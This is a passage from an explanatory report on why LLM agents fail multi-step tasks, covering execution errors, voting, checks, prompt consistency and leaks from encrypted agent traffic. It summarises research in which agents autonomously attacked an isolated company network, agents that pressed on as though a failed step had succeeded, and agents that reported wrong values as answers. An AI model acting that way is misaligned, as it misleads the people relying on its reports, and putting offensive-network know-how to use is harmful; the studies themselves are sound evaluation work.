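Liu and colleagues also report that agents got back on track before failing in only 3% of failed runs, and they conclude that agents rarely recover from a wrong turn. The figure can't support that conclusion because it leaves out runs in which an agent took a wrong turn, recovered and solved the task. Measuring how often agents recover would require counting wrong turns in successful runs too.

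### Correct steps, badly executed

An agent can choose the right step and still carry it out incorrectly. In PlanBench-XL, 52% of GPT-5.4 Mini's tool calls were invalid, for instance because the agent called a tool it had not found or lacked a required input. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.4 and under 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Strong models rarely make invalid calls when each tool has a short, tidy list of inputs.

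An agent with a plan can still struggle to carry out individual steps on real computers. For *Autonomous Adversary*, a study done on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) ran agents in an isolated copy of a company network. The agents wrote their own commands instead of filling in the inputs of ready-made tools. Even the runs that finished every task needed several attempts at some steps. One set-up step succeeded on the fourth try, after malformed commands and a denied permission. Another step took nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens.

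A score for the whole run does not reflect these failed attempts. If the invoice agent sends four malformed insertions before one succeeds, the accounts are still correct, and the errors can be seen only in the bill and the log. Each extra attempt is also another chance to do harm, such as inserting only half of the rows.

### Failures that look like successes

Liu and colleagues tested one kind of substitute tool at a time in PlanBench-XL, and the kind that returned nonsense without an error produced the lowest accuracy for all four models. Agents never passed an error message on as an input to a later call, but they passed on the nonsensical value in 42% of cases overall, 56% for GPT-5.4 and 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. Substitutes that did a different job caused little harm because agents read their descriptions and almost never called them.

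These values were deliberately absurd, and a simple plausibility check would have caught many of them. An exchange rate from last month would be much harder to spot than a refund status of "tuna", so agents may accept ordinary wrong values more than 42% of the time.

An agent may ignore a failure even when something else detects it. Mamun and colleagues used a second copy of the model to examine the output after each task and judge whether the agent had met the task's goal. In one run, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens on a step that kept timing out or failing. The judge correctly marked the step as unfinished, but nothing in the scaffold stopped the agent from moving on. The agent continued as though it had the access that the step should have provided, the next machine refused it, and the run ended short of its goal.

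### Repeating, giving up and guessing

An agent that notices a failure often tries the same thing again in slightly different words. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three stalled runs by an older system that used the model Kimi K2.5, and found this pattern, which they call fixation, in all three. In one run, the agent repeated a single tactic for about ten rounds with small variations. Mamun and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 15 attempts at one step, using about 260,000 tokens, and never produced evidence that any of them had worked.

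How a failed run ends depends heavily on the model. In PlanBench-XL, four models had quite different habits.

| Model | Most common ending of a failed run | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | States that it can't find the answer | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gives a wrong value as the answer | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gives a wrong value as the answer | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching without a useful tool call | 91% |

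GPT-5.4 gave up even though its instructions said that every task had a solution, and it did so slightly more often (81%) when tools were blocked. For someone like the clerk, giving up is still the best of the three endings, because it leaves the job to a person. Endless searching wastes money but is easy to see. A wrong value looks exactly like a right one, though the agent could often have caught it by checking where it came from, since no relevant tool call had produced it.

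### Is the bottleneck planning or execution?

The two security studies disagree about what holds agents back. Lovelace and colleagues suggest that the main problem is planning, and that agents will improve as models get better at choosing an approach and committing to it. Mamun and colleagues argue that forming a plan is often not the main difficulty, and that agents fail because they can't reliably carry out and check the steps.

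Lovelace and colleagues tested a different explanation, that agents stall because they lose track of earlier findings. They compared an older system, in which a person typed the commands that Kimi K2.5 proposed, with a newer one that ran Claude Opus 4.8 without help. On three public practice machines, the newer system succeeded in every run they counted. The older one solved the easiest machine in all five runs but stalled on the other two, with seven to nine of 14 subtasks done. The researchers then gave each system a store of notes about what it had already examined.

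The notes did not improve the outcomes (nor did Khanal and colleagues' notebook). The group tested the older system with notes only on the easiest machine, where they nearly tripled its reasoning time per round, from 99 to 287 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the newer system never forgot anything that mattered on these short exercises, so the notes had nothing to fix. The experiment shows that extra memory doesn't help when an agent isn't forgetting, but it can't show whether memory would help on a task long enough for forgetting to begin.

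The case for planning rests on reading the transcripts of stalled runs. Three come from the older, weaker system, and in one of them the agent repeated an analysis as though it had never done it. The other three are long runs with Claude Opus 5, in which the agent kept surveying. In that system the planner receives only a summary of the run, the last four finished tasks and a handful of recent findings. It might survey less if it had more of the record. Lovelace and colleagues ran these trials without the notes, and they say the obvious next experiment is to repeat them with the notes switched on.

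The two systems differ in model, scaffold, memory and degree of human involvement, so the comparison can't show which difference made the newer one better. Each condition has one to five runs. The practice machines also have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

Mamun and colleagues' design is closer to a test of planning because models worked in three modes. In one, a person listed the tasks and specified what evidence would show that each was complete. In another, the agent wrote its own list and criteria. In the fully autonomous mode, the agent received only the goal and basic facts about its starting point, then surveyed the network and planned from there. The table gives the tasks completed by the four models that ran in every mode, first in the simpler scenario and then in the harder one.

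| Model | Expert's plan | Agent's own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9; 6 of 10 | 10 of 20; 4 of 20 | 16 of 20; 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9; 6 of 10 | 19 of 20; 8 of 20 | 5 of 20; 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9; 5 of 10 | 6 of 13; 2 of 15 | 2 of 10; 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9; 4 of 10 | 5 of 9; 2 of 11 | 4 of 11; 3 of 11 |

The expert's plan gave the highest completion rate in seven of the eight comparisons. In the simpler scenario, every model also used the fewest tokens with that plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished in 17 minutes with 129,000 tokens, but took 199 minutes and 1.25 million tokens when it worked autonomously. In the harder scenario, however, all four models used more tokens with the expert's plan than with their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 515,000 with the expert's plan and 164,000 with its own.

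The percentages are not fully comparable. The expert's list has nine or ten items, while the agents wrote their own lists of 9 to 20, and an agent that splits the easy parts into many small tasks scores higher for the same work. The percentages also come from the best of several runs in each mode. Results varied more when agents planned for themselves, so picking the best run raises those modes' scores more, and the expert plan's real lead may be larger. Mamun and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand only for the runs with an expert's plan.

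With those reservations, the results suggest that both planning and execution cause failures. In the harder scenario, the average completion rate for these four models was 23% with the agent's own plan and 53% with the expert's, a large enough gain to suggest that planning is a serious obstacle. Yet about half the tasks remained undone even with the expert's plan, which points to execution. (Later tasks depend on earlier ones, so one failed step may leave several tasks undone.) The expert's list also came with precise criteria for success, so the study can't separate the effect of a better plan from that of better checks.

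Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. When an agent tries the same failing tactic ten times, Lovelace and colleagues count it as a planning failure, because the agent should have changed its approach. Mamun and colleagues see similar retry loops as problems with execution and verification. They mostly use "planning" to mean drawing up the task list at the start, whereas Lovelace and colleagues include every later choice about what to try next. PlanBench-XL's evidence on drift concerns those later choices. Its agents often picked another tool when a useful one was available, which is a planning failure only in the wider sense.

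Neither security study includes a purely reactive agent. Even the autonomous mode began with a survey and a list of tasks, so the studies can't show whether writing a plan is better than reacting step by step. An experiment that separated planning from execution would keep the model and scaffold the same and independently vary who writes the plan and whether the agent writes its own commands or calls functions already tested to work. If the expert's plan helped just as much with the tested functions, that would show that the expert's advantage comes from the plan.

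### Checks and replanning

In PlanBench-XL, agents reused bad values in 42% of cases when nothing marked the values as bad, and in none when the tool returned an error. A check that turns a silent failure into an explicit error should therefore stop most bad values from spreading. For the invoices, a short program could count the rows after each insertion and compare their total with the total in the supplier's file.

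If each step of the 20-step invoice run succeeds 95% of the time and no step is retried, the whole run succeeds 36% of the time. Suppose a check catches every failure and allows one fresh attempt, which also has a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 99.75%, and the whole run succeeds 95% of the time. This adds about one extra model call per run, plus the checks themselves. If the check catches only half of the failures, the run succeeds 59% of the time.

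Retrying after a failed check assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which isn't true of agents that repeat themselves. It also assumes that someone can write the check. A program can easily compare totals, but no short program can confirm that an agent has found every duplicate invoice when two suppliers describe the same delivery differently.

A model can judge such cases, but less reliably. Mamun and colleagues report that their judge sometimes rejected good work and sometimes accepted weak evidence, and they recommend tying each check to something concrete, such as a file that must exist. In the newer system that Lovelace and colleagues tested, an ordinary program rather than a model controls the record of the run, and it accepts a finding only if the text matches real output word for word. This keeps invented results out of the record, but the three long runs still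 stalled, because an agent can collect true findings without getting closer to its goal.

Strict checks sometimes reject good work. An early version of that program rejected tasks whose descriptions told the agent not to do something, because it treated any mention of an action as a request to perform it. The researchers had to fix this before they could run their trials. After a wrong rejection, the agent has to try again at least once, and sometimes the run fails.

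Once a check has failed, the agent has to replan, and current agents are poor at this. Liu and colleagues tried to help in the blocked version of PlanBench-XL. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, their software prompted it to continue exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than five percentage points, even though the software had the right answer, which a real user does not. The prompt did not identify which step had gone wrong or which tool had returned nonsense. More time and a general prompt are therefore not enough, but the experiment did not test whether a more specific message would work.

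Replanning sometimes succeeds. In Mamun and colleagues' simpler scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of the 20 tasks on its own list, tried a different route and still reached the final goal. To help agents do this more often, Lovelace and colleagues propose that the scaffold record the agent's current approach, limit the number of attempts at it, and force a change when the limit is reached, but they have not yet tested this. A limit set too low could end an approach that would have worked, since some steps in Mamun and colleagues' study succeeded only after several tries.

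### Voting on small steps

Another remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each attempt at a step is independently right with probability *p*, and the scaffold takes the majority of three. The probability that at least two attempts are right is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At *p* = 95%, this is 99.3%, which raises the chance of a fully correct 20-step run from 36% to 86%. At *p* = 50%, the vote makes no difference. Below 50%, it lowers the chance of a right answer if the wrong answers agree with one another, for example from 40% to 35%.

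The formula also requires the errors to be independent, meaning that a mistake in one attempt doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the others. Suppose the 5% error rate consists of 3% of steps that the model always gets wrong in the same way and random slips on the rest. The vote removes nearly all of the slips but none of the repeated errors, so the 20-step run succeeds only 53% of the time. For example, if a supplier writes 03/04 to mean 4 March and the model reads it as 3 April in all three attempts, the vote selects the wrong date.

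Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, made each move. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the new position.

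Their scaffold keeps collecting votes until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, which is a stricter rule than a majority of three. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability *p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³), where *p* is the chance that a single vote is right. With one error in 1,000 attempts, roughly the rate that the researchers saw on short replies, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, and a million-step run succeeds 99.9% of the time. A majority of three would complete the run only about 4% of the time, and a single attempt per move almost never would. The full run had no errors.

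The researchers had some evidence that the errors were independent. They gave the model the same 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. At one error per 1,000 steps, about ten would have failed twice if the errors always fell on the same steps, and almost none if the errors were independent. The test therefore rules out errors that fall mostly on the same steps, but it can't detect a few steps among a million that the model repeatedly gets wrong. The full run had some of these, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting, and more steps than expected got two wrong answers in the first two votes.

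Part of Meyerson and colleagues' remedy was to discard suspicious replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and badly formatted replies often came from confused reasoning. The team first used a program that repaired the formatting. When they discarded such replies and asked again, fewer steps got two wrong answers in a row. A scaffold that repairs malformed output may therefore hide a useful sign of confused reasoning.

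The table compares these methods on the 20-step invoice task, with a 95% chance of success per attempt. Attempts are treated as independent in every row except the one on shared errors.

| Method | Chance that the whole run succeeds | Model calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 36% | 1 |
| Check that catches half the failures, one fresh retry | 59% | 1.03 |
| Check that catches every failure, one fresh retry | 95% | 1.05 |
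| Majority of three, with 3% of steps always wrong | 53% | 3 |
| Majority of three | 86% | 3 |
| First answer to lead by three votes | 99.7% | 3.3 |

A good check takes much less compute than a vote, but a vote works even when nobody knows what the right answer looks like. The compute needed for voting grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the lead the winner needs grows with the logarithm of the task's length. Compute rises steeply if each vote covers many steps. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with 99% success per step, voting on blocks of 100 steps takes 2.7 times as much compute as voting on single steps. Blocks of 1,000 take about 23,000 times as much, because two attempts at a long block rarely agree.

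The Towers of Hanoi also suit voting unusually well, because every move has one right answer and votes count as equal only if they match exactly. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only execution. Exact matching also works for the amount on an invoice, and for the next database request if the scaffold compares the proposed requests before executing one. It doesn't work for plans, because two good plans for the invoices would rarely have the same wording. Meyerson and colleagues have begun extending the method to splitting up a task, with promising early results on multiplying long numbers, but they regard this as future work.

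They also suggest rewording the prompt for each vote to reduce shared errors. If one wording confuses the model at a particular step, the other votes may still avoid the same mistake.

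## Does a fixed prompting strategy make an agent more consistent?

A fixed prompting strategy is a combination of instructions, worked examples and a reasoning format that an agent uses unchanged for every task and step. It may also prescribe the order of the steps. For the invoices, it might tell the agent to read all the files first and write a thought before each action, and include two sample runs to imitate.

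A fixed prompting strategy works best on tasks that resemble the ones it was written for. It doesn't make repeated runs identical, and it can lead an agent to make the same mistake every time. The studies of repeated runs in this section all kept the prompt unchanged between runs, so something else caused the variation they found.

### What still varies when the prompt stays the same

Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to reduce, because at temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely next piece of text. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models as ReAct agents with three tools (search, open an article, give the answer). Each model answered the same 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and every question required facts from more than one article. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different paths per question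 across the ten runs, and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2.

Mehta then compared temperatures on 20 of the questions, with five runs each. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took essentially the same path every time, down from an average of 1.7 and 2.2 different paths at 0.7. Llama still took 2.3. Accuracy hardly changed, with Gemini getting 75% right and Claude 85% at both settings.

These runs lasted only four or five steps, and longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The 60,000 runs had about 31 tool calls each. At temperature zero, the programming model DeepSWE-preview's scores on the whole benchmark still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% with the simpler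 scaffold. It averaged 20.4%, compared with 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers conclude that random exploration helps this model find solutions. Devstral-2 scored about 64% at both temperatures, but its higher temperature was only 0.2.

A benchmark average hides much of the variation between runs of the same task. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs but only 15.5% in all five, so on about 37% of tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

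Runs differ even at temperature zero mainly because the load on providers' servers varies, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects the result because computers round after each addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

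Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were the same. The change made the software slower, and a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only people who run the model on their own servers can make this change, so the clerk, who uses a hosted model, has to accept whatever the provider does.

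Tool results vary as well. An exchange rate may change overnight, and a second run on the same database will find the rows that the first run inserted. The articles in Mehta's study never changed between runs, so real agents probably vary more than his results suggest. Users also phrase the same request differently, and many agents were less accurate when Princeton's test reworded requests.

### Which parts of a run repeat

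*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured separately how consistently agents choose the same tools and how consistently they give those tools the same inputs. Each of six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. The tasks included finding a free slot in a calendar and adding up the value of a company's stock. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, with a prompt of a few general sentences and no worked examples.

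Tool sequence similarity (TSS) measures how closely an agent's runs match in the order of their tool calls. For each pair of runs, it takes the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of calls into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one invoice run lists the folder, reads two files, fetches a rate and inserts rows, while another fetches the rate between the two reads. The sequences differ by two substitutions, so the pair scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, even though both runs produce the same accounts. TSS is the average score over all 45 pairs of ten runs.

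Argument consistency (AC) compares the inputs at each step. It divides the number of inputs that two calls share by the number of distinct inputs across both. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text share two of four distinct inputs, which gives 0.5.

| Model | TSS | AC | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
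| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

On average, TSS was 0.87 and AC 0.69, so agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs more. These scores slightly exaggerate the gap, because when two runs call different tools at a step, their inputs usually score 0 there too. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Consistency also varied with the type of task.

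| Task type | TSS | AC |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Looking up data | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Vague requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

One vague request was "Get me ready for the investor call." Yagubyan concludes that clearer requests improve consistency more than a better model does, but reports the two effects on different scales. On a common scale, vagueness explains 8 to 9% of the variation in AC, about the same as the choice of model (8%). For TSS, the choice of model explains 15% of the variation and vagueness about 5%. Most of the model effect seems to come from Llama, which scored well below the other five models.

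The tasks were also short, and even the hard ones took only about three tool calls on average. Runs that short have few later calls, so it is unsurprising that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two calls. The order was less stable on the Princeton group's longer tasks.

### Can TSS predict success without known answers?

TSS can be computed from repeated runs alone, without knowing the right answers, so it would be useful if it predicted success. Yagubyan scored every run and found 77.1% correct. Where TSS was high (0.90 or more), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was low. AC had almost no relationship with success.

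TSS correlates with success, but only at 0.32, which means that it explains about a tenth of the variation in success. The reported significance levels fit a sample of about 75 combinations of model and task, but six models and 19 tasks make 114, so the calculation seems to leave some out. The two measures also overlap, because a run counted as correct only if the agent called every required tool. An agent that skipped one in some of its runs therefore lowered both its TSS and its success rate.

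TSS also describes a set of runs, but a company would usually want to know whether a particular run went wrong. Yagubyan suggests recording a typical sequence for each kind of task and flagging any run whose first two calls differ from it, but the study did not test how many failures this would catch or how many good runs it would flag.

TSS would miss the worst errors on the invoices, which are in the inputs to the tools. An agent could read 03/04 as 3 April in four of ten runs and still call exactly the same tools in all ten, giving it a TSS of 1. Yagubyan found that variation in inputs was harmless. But the inputs that varied in those tasks were mostly search terms and the wording of messages, whereas in bookkeeping they are dates and amounts.

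### When the strategy fits one kind of task

The best-known evidence that a prompting strategy can depend on the type of task comes from *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), which tested ReAct on AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves objects around a house. The game has six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere, heating it first, or putting two objects in one place. ReAct's original prompts gave the agent two worked examples, always of the same type as the task it was about to do. Verma and colleagues changed the examples but kept the tasks the same.

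| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type as the task | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
| Two of another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |
| One of each type, the matching one last | 32% | Too long for the model | 23.3% | 50% |

When the two examples in the prompt came from another type of task, every model nearly always failed, although the task types share most of their actions. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. The researchers conclude that the models were largely copying the examples.

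The other conclusion, that the reasoning in ReAct's thoughts hardly matters, has weaker support. The three OpenAI models did better when all the reasoning came at the start instead of between actions, and about as well or better when the thoughts in the examples were a stock phrase with no information about the task. But with the stock phrase, the success rate of Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models, fell from 56.6% to 30%. GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 60 tasks each, so a difference of a few percentage points could be chance, but the drop with mismatched examples is much too large for that.

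Newer models probably depend less on examples. Yagubyan's agents had none, yet most of them called the right tools. The choice of examples can still change a model's answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tried ten sets of worked examples on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that models changed their answer at least once on a large share of the questions. This measure makes models look unstable, because a change becomes more likely with each additional set.

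In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested two fixed instructions on newer models. Agents attempted each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times, with ten tasks from each of five software projects. The first instruction told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing any code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 65.2% of runs without it and 64.8% with it, and GPT-5 in 44.4% without it and 46.0% with it. The second instruction, tested only on GPT-5, was to write a failing test first, and the success rate with it was 44.0%.

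The test-first instruction raised GPT-5's success rate by four to six percentage points on three projects and lowered it by eight and ten points on the other two. Mehta attributes this to test writing using up the agent's budget on hard tasks, which seems unlikely because the runs averaged 17 steps and the limit was 250. Each project had only 50 runs, so the largest change was five runs, and much of the pattern could be chance.

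The test-first instruction also seems to have made GPT-5 less consistent. The number of tasks on which it submitted a wrong fix in all five runs fell from 19 to 16, while its overall success rate stayed the same. If it still submitted a fix in every run, more of its failures were on tasks that it solved in other runs.

Changes in the material an agent works on can matter more than changes in its instructions. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, reworded instructions in some tests and altered the material in others, for example by reordering the columns of a database, changing its date formats or renaming functions in a program. They report that agents that coped well with rewording often failed after the structural changes. The five suppliers' files differ in these ways, so a strategy tuned on one supplier's layout may fail on the next.

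A fixed scaffold does not guarantee a fixed approach either. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, trained a program to predict whether a coding run would succeed from twelve features, such as its length and the share of steps spent editing. They then scored how similar the features driving each prediction were across runs, where 1 means the same features mattered to the same degree in every run. Three Llama models that used the same scaffold scored 0.31 to 0.35 on repeated attempts at the same task, but 0.07 to 0.09 across different tasks.

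GPT-4o and two Claude models scored 0.77 to 0.83 across tasks, but Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that differences between scaffolds may explain the gap. The scores also depend heavily on the method. When the researchers compared the twelve features directly, all six models scored between 0.28 and 0.54, in no clear order.

### Adapting the strategy to the task

An alternative to a fixed strategy is to choose worked examples for each task. ReAct's original AlfWorld prompts did this by always matching the examples to the task type. The researchers knew the type in advance, but in practice a system would have to identify it. If a program chose the examples and got the type wrong one time in ten, then at Claude 3 Opus's success rates the agent would succeed 0.9 × 56.6% + 0.1 × 6.6% = 51.6% of the time, about what it achieved with all six examples in the prompt. Choosing examples therefore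 helps only if the choice is nearly always right.

Another option is to revise the prompt after failures. Verma and colleagues tried something similar by adding two failed actions to each worked example. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 50% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%, while the other two models' rates changed little. When the examples also explained the failures, Claude 3 Opus's rate dropped to 30%. But the researchers invented these mistakes, and a prompt that draws on an agent's own failures might work better. Yagubyan notes that earlier research found mixed effects from having models criticise their own attempts.

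Revised prompts also need retesting on tasks that used to succeed. If someone had added the test-first instruction because GPT-5 was failing on the three projects where it helped, they might have missed the losses on the other two. After each change, the clerk would have to rerun the agent on all five suppliers, including those it already handled well.

The most thorough change is to set the order of the steps in ordinary code instead of the prompt, which turns the agent into a workflow. A program could open each invoice file in turn, have the model extract the rows, and then convert the dates and currencies, insert the results and compare the totals itself. Every run would follow the same sequence, so the TSS would be 1, and the model would be called about five times instead of 21. The rows that the model extracts could still vary, so the checks belong at that step. Like any workflow, though,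 the program might fail on an unforeseen case, such as a sixth supplier who sends photographs of paper invoices.

A fixed strategy is the better choice when every task has the same form and someone already knows a good procedure. Meyerson and colleagues used the same strategy for all million moves of their puzzle without an error. In Mamun and colleagues' security tests, an expert's plan usually beat the agent's own. A fixed strategy is also easier to test, because last month's results still apply to today's agent unless the provider has changed the model. When tasks differ in kind, it is safer to sort them by type, use a separately tested strategy for each type, and send any task that fits no type to a person.

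### Consistently wrong

Suppose the clerk has ten batches of invoices and two agents, each of which gets 80% of batches right. The first always fails the same two batches. The second has an independent 80% chance of getting each batch right, and its wrong answers match one another. The table shows how often each agent gives correct accounts under different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Always fails the same two | Fails at random |
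|---|---|---|
| None, one run per batch | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three runs | 80% | 90% |
| A check that catches every failure, then one retry | 80% | 96% |
| Accept a batch only when three runs agree | 80% of all batches | 98% of the 52% accepted |
| A person does the two batches that the first agent fails | 100% | 84% |

Voting and retrying help only the second agent. With the first, the clerk needs to find the two bad batches and either handle them by hand or give the agent a different strategy for them. The first agent's pass^5 is 80% and the second's is 33%, so the first looks more reliable even though both produce the same number of wrong accounts.

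Real agents fall between these extremes. In Mehta's question-answering study, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally accurate, but they erred in very different ways. The last column is calculated from Mehta's figures.

| Model | Right in one run | Right by majority of ten | Right when three runs agree | Chance that two more runs repeat a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 26% |
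| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 62% |

Voting helped Llama most and didn't help Gemini at all. Gemini's answers were hardly more trustworthy when three runs agreed. Accepting only unanimous answers worked well for the other three models, though it left 38 to 46% of the questions unanswered. Some of the repeated errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Among the hard questions that models were consistently marked wrong on, Mehta found that about 30% of the answers were correct but worded differently from the official one.

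For Gemini, variation in paths between runs was a better sign of error than variation in answers. Gemini was right on 86.5% of questions when its ten runs took at most two different paths, and on 41.2% when they took four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both more paths and more errors. The number of paths is still useful for deciding which answers to check, because it helps identify the hard questions. Mehta also compared agreement between runs with stated confidence in three models, and agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better in all three.

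Repetition is a weaker safeguard in programming. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run of Mehta's coding study but solved the task in only 44% of them, and on 19 of the 50 tasks all five of its fixes were wrong. Mehta points out that these wrong fixes resembled one another far more than fixes for different tasks do, with an average text overlap of 0.27 against 0.01. But GPT-5's fixes for the same task, right or wrong, overlapped by 0.29 on average, so similarity can't identify the wrong ones, which only the project's own tests revealed.

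The clerk can find out which kind of agent is doing the invoices by running each of the ten batches five times and comparing the results with accounts that a person has checked. An agent that fails at random would get all five runs right on about three batches and four out of five on about four more. The chance of it getting all five wrong on a given batch is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. A batch that fails all five times therefore almost certainly contains something the agent can't handle, and a sixth run would fail too.

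## What does an agent's network traffic reveal, and to whom?

An agent that processes the same invoices ten times may make different mistakes each time, but the timing of its network traffic stays much the same because every run alternates between calling the model and waiting for a tool. Two kinds of outsider can observe this traffic without access to the laptop the agent runs on.

A network observer, who sees only encrypted data, can be anyone on the path between the laptop and the servers it contacts, such as the company's network team, an internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. A website's operator can read only the agent's requests to that site.

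### What encryption leaves visible

Networks carry data in small blocks called packets. TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, does not disguise the size of these packets. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025), a piece of encrypted data is longer than the original by a small constant amount, so anyone who records it can estimate the original's length. They stress that this is not a flaw in the encryption itself.

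The leak matters for language models because providers stream replies in small pieces. If each token travels separately, the reply "The invoice is paid" produces pieces of 3, 8, 3 and 5 characters, counting spaces. Weiss and colleagues used such lengths in a 2024 attack, summarised by Canale and Soulis, to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' replies and infer the topic of 53%. Major providers have since started sending several tokens together and padding packets to round sizes.

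McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could still infer a conversation's topic when the replies are encrypted. They asked 28 hosted models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to categorize new ones, to pick out the money-laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the replies. For 17 of the models, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of money-laundering questions it catches).

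The researchers also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they estimate that the classifier could catch 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms. Their data can't support that estimate. A classifier that made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about one in 3,900. At that rate, 100,000 conversations, ten of them about money laundering, would produce at most two true alarms and about 26 false ones. The topic clearly leaks, but the experiment was too small to show that an observer could reliably pick out rare conversations.

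### How an agent's run becomes a pattern

When a person chats with a model, the traffic usually consists of a short upload, a longer streamed reply and a pause while the person reads. If the invoice agent's first prompt is 40 kilobytes and each step adds 5 kilobytes to the history, the laptop would instead send 21 uploads that grow steadily from 40 to 140 kilobytes. Most of the replies would be short because they contain only a tool request, and each would be followed by a gap while the tool runs. A scaffold that refers back to earlier replies instead of resending the history would have smaller uploads, but the gaps would remain.

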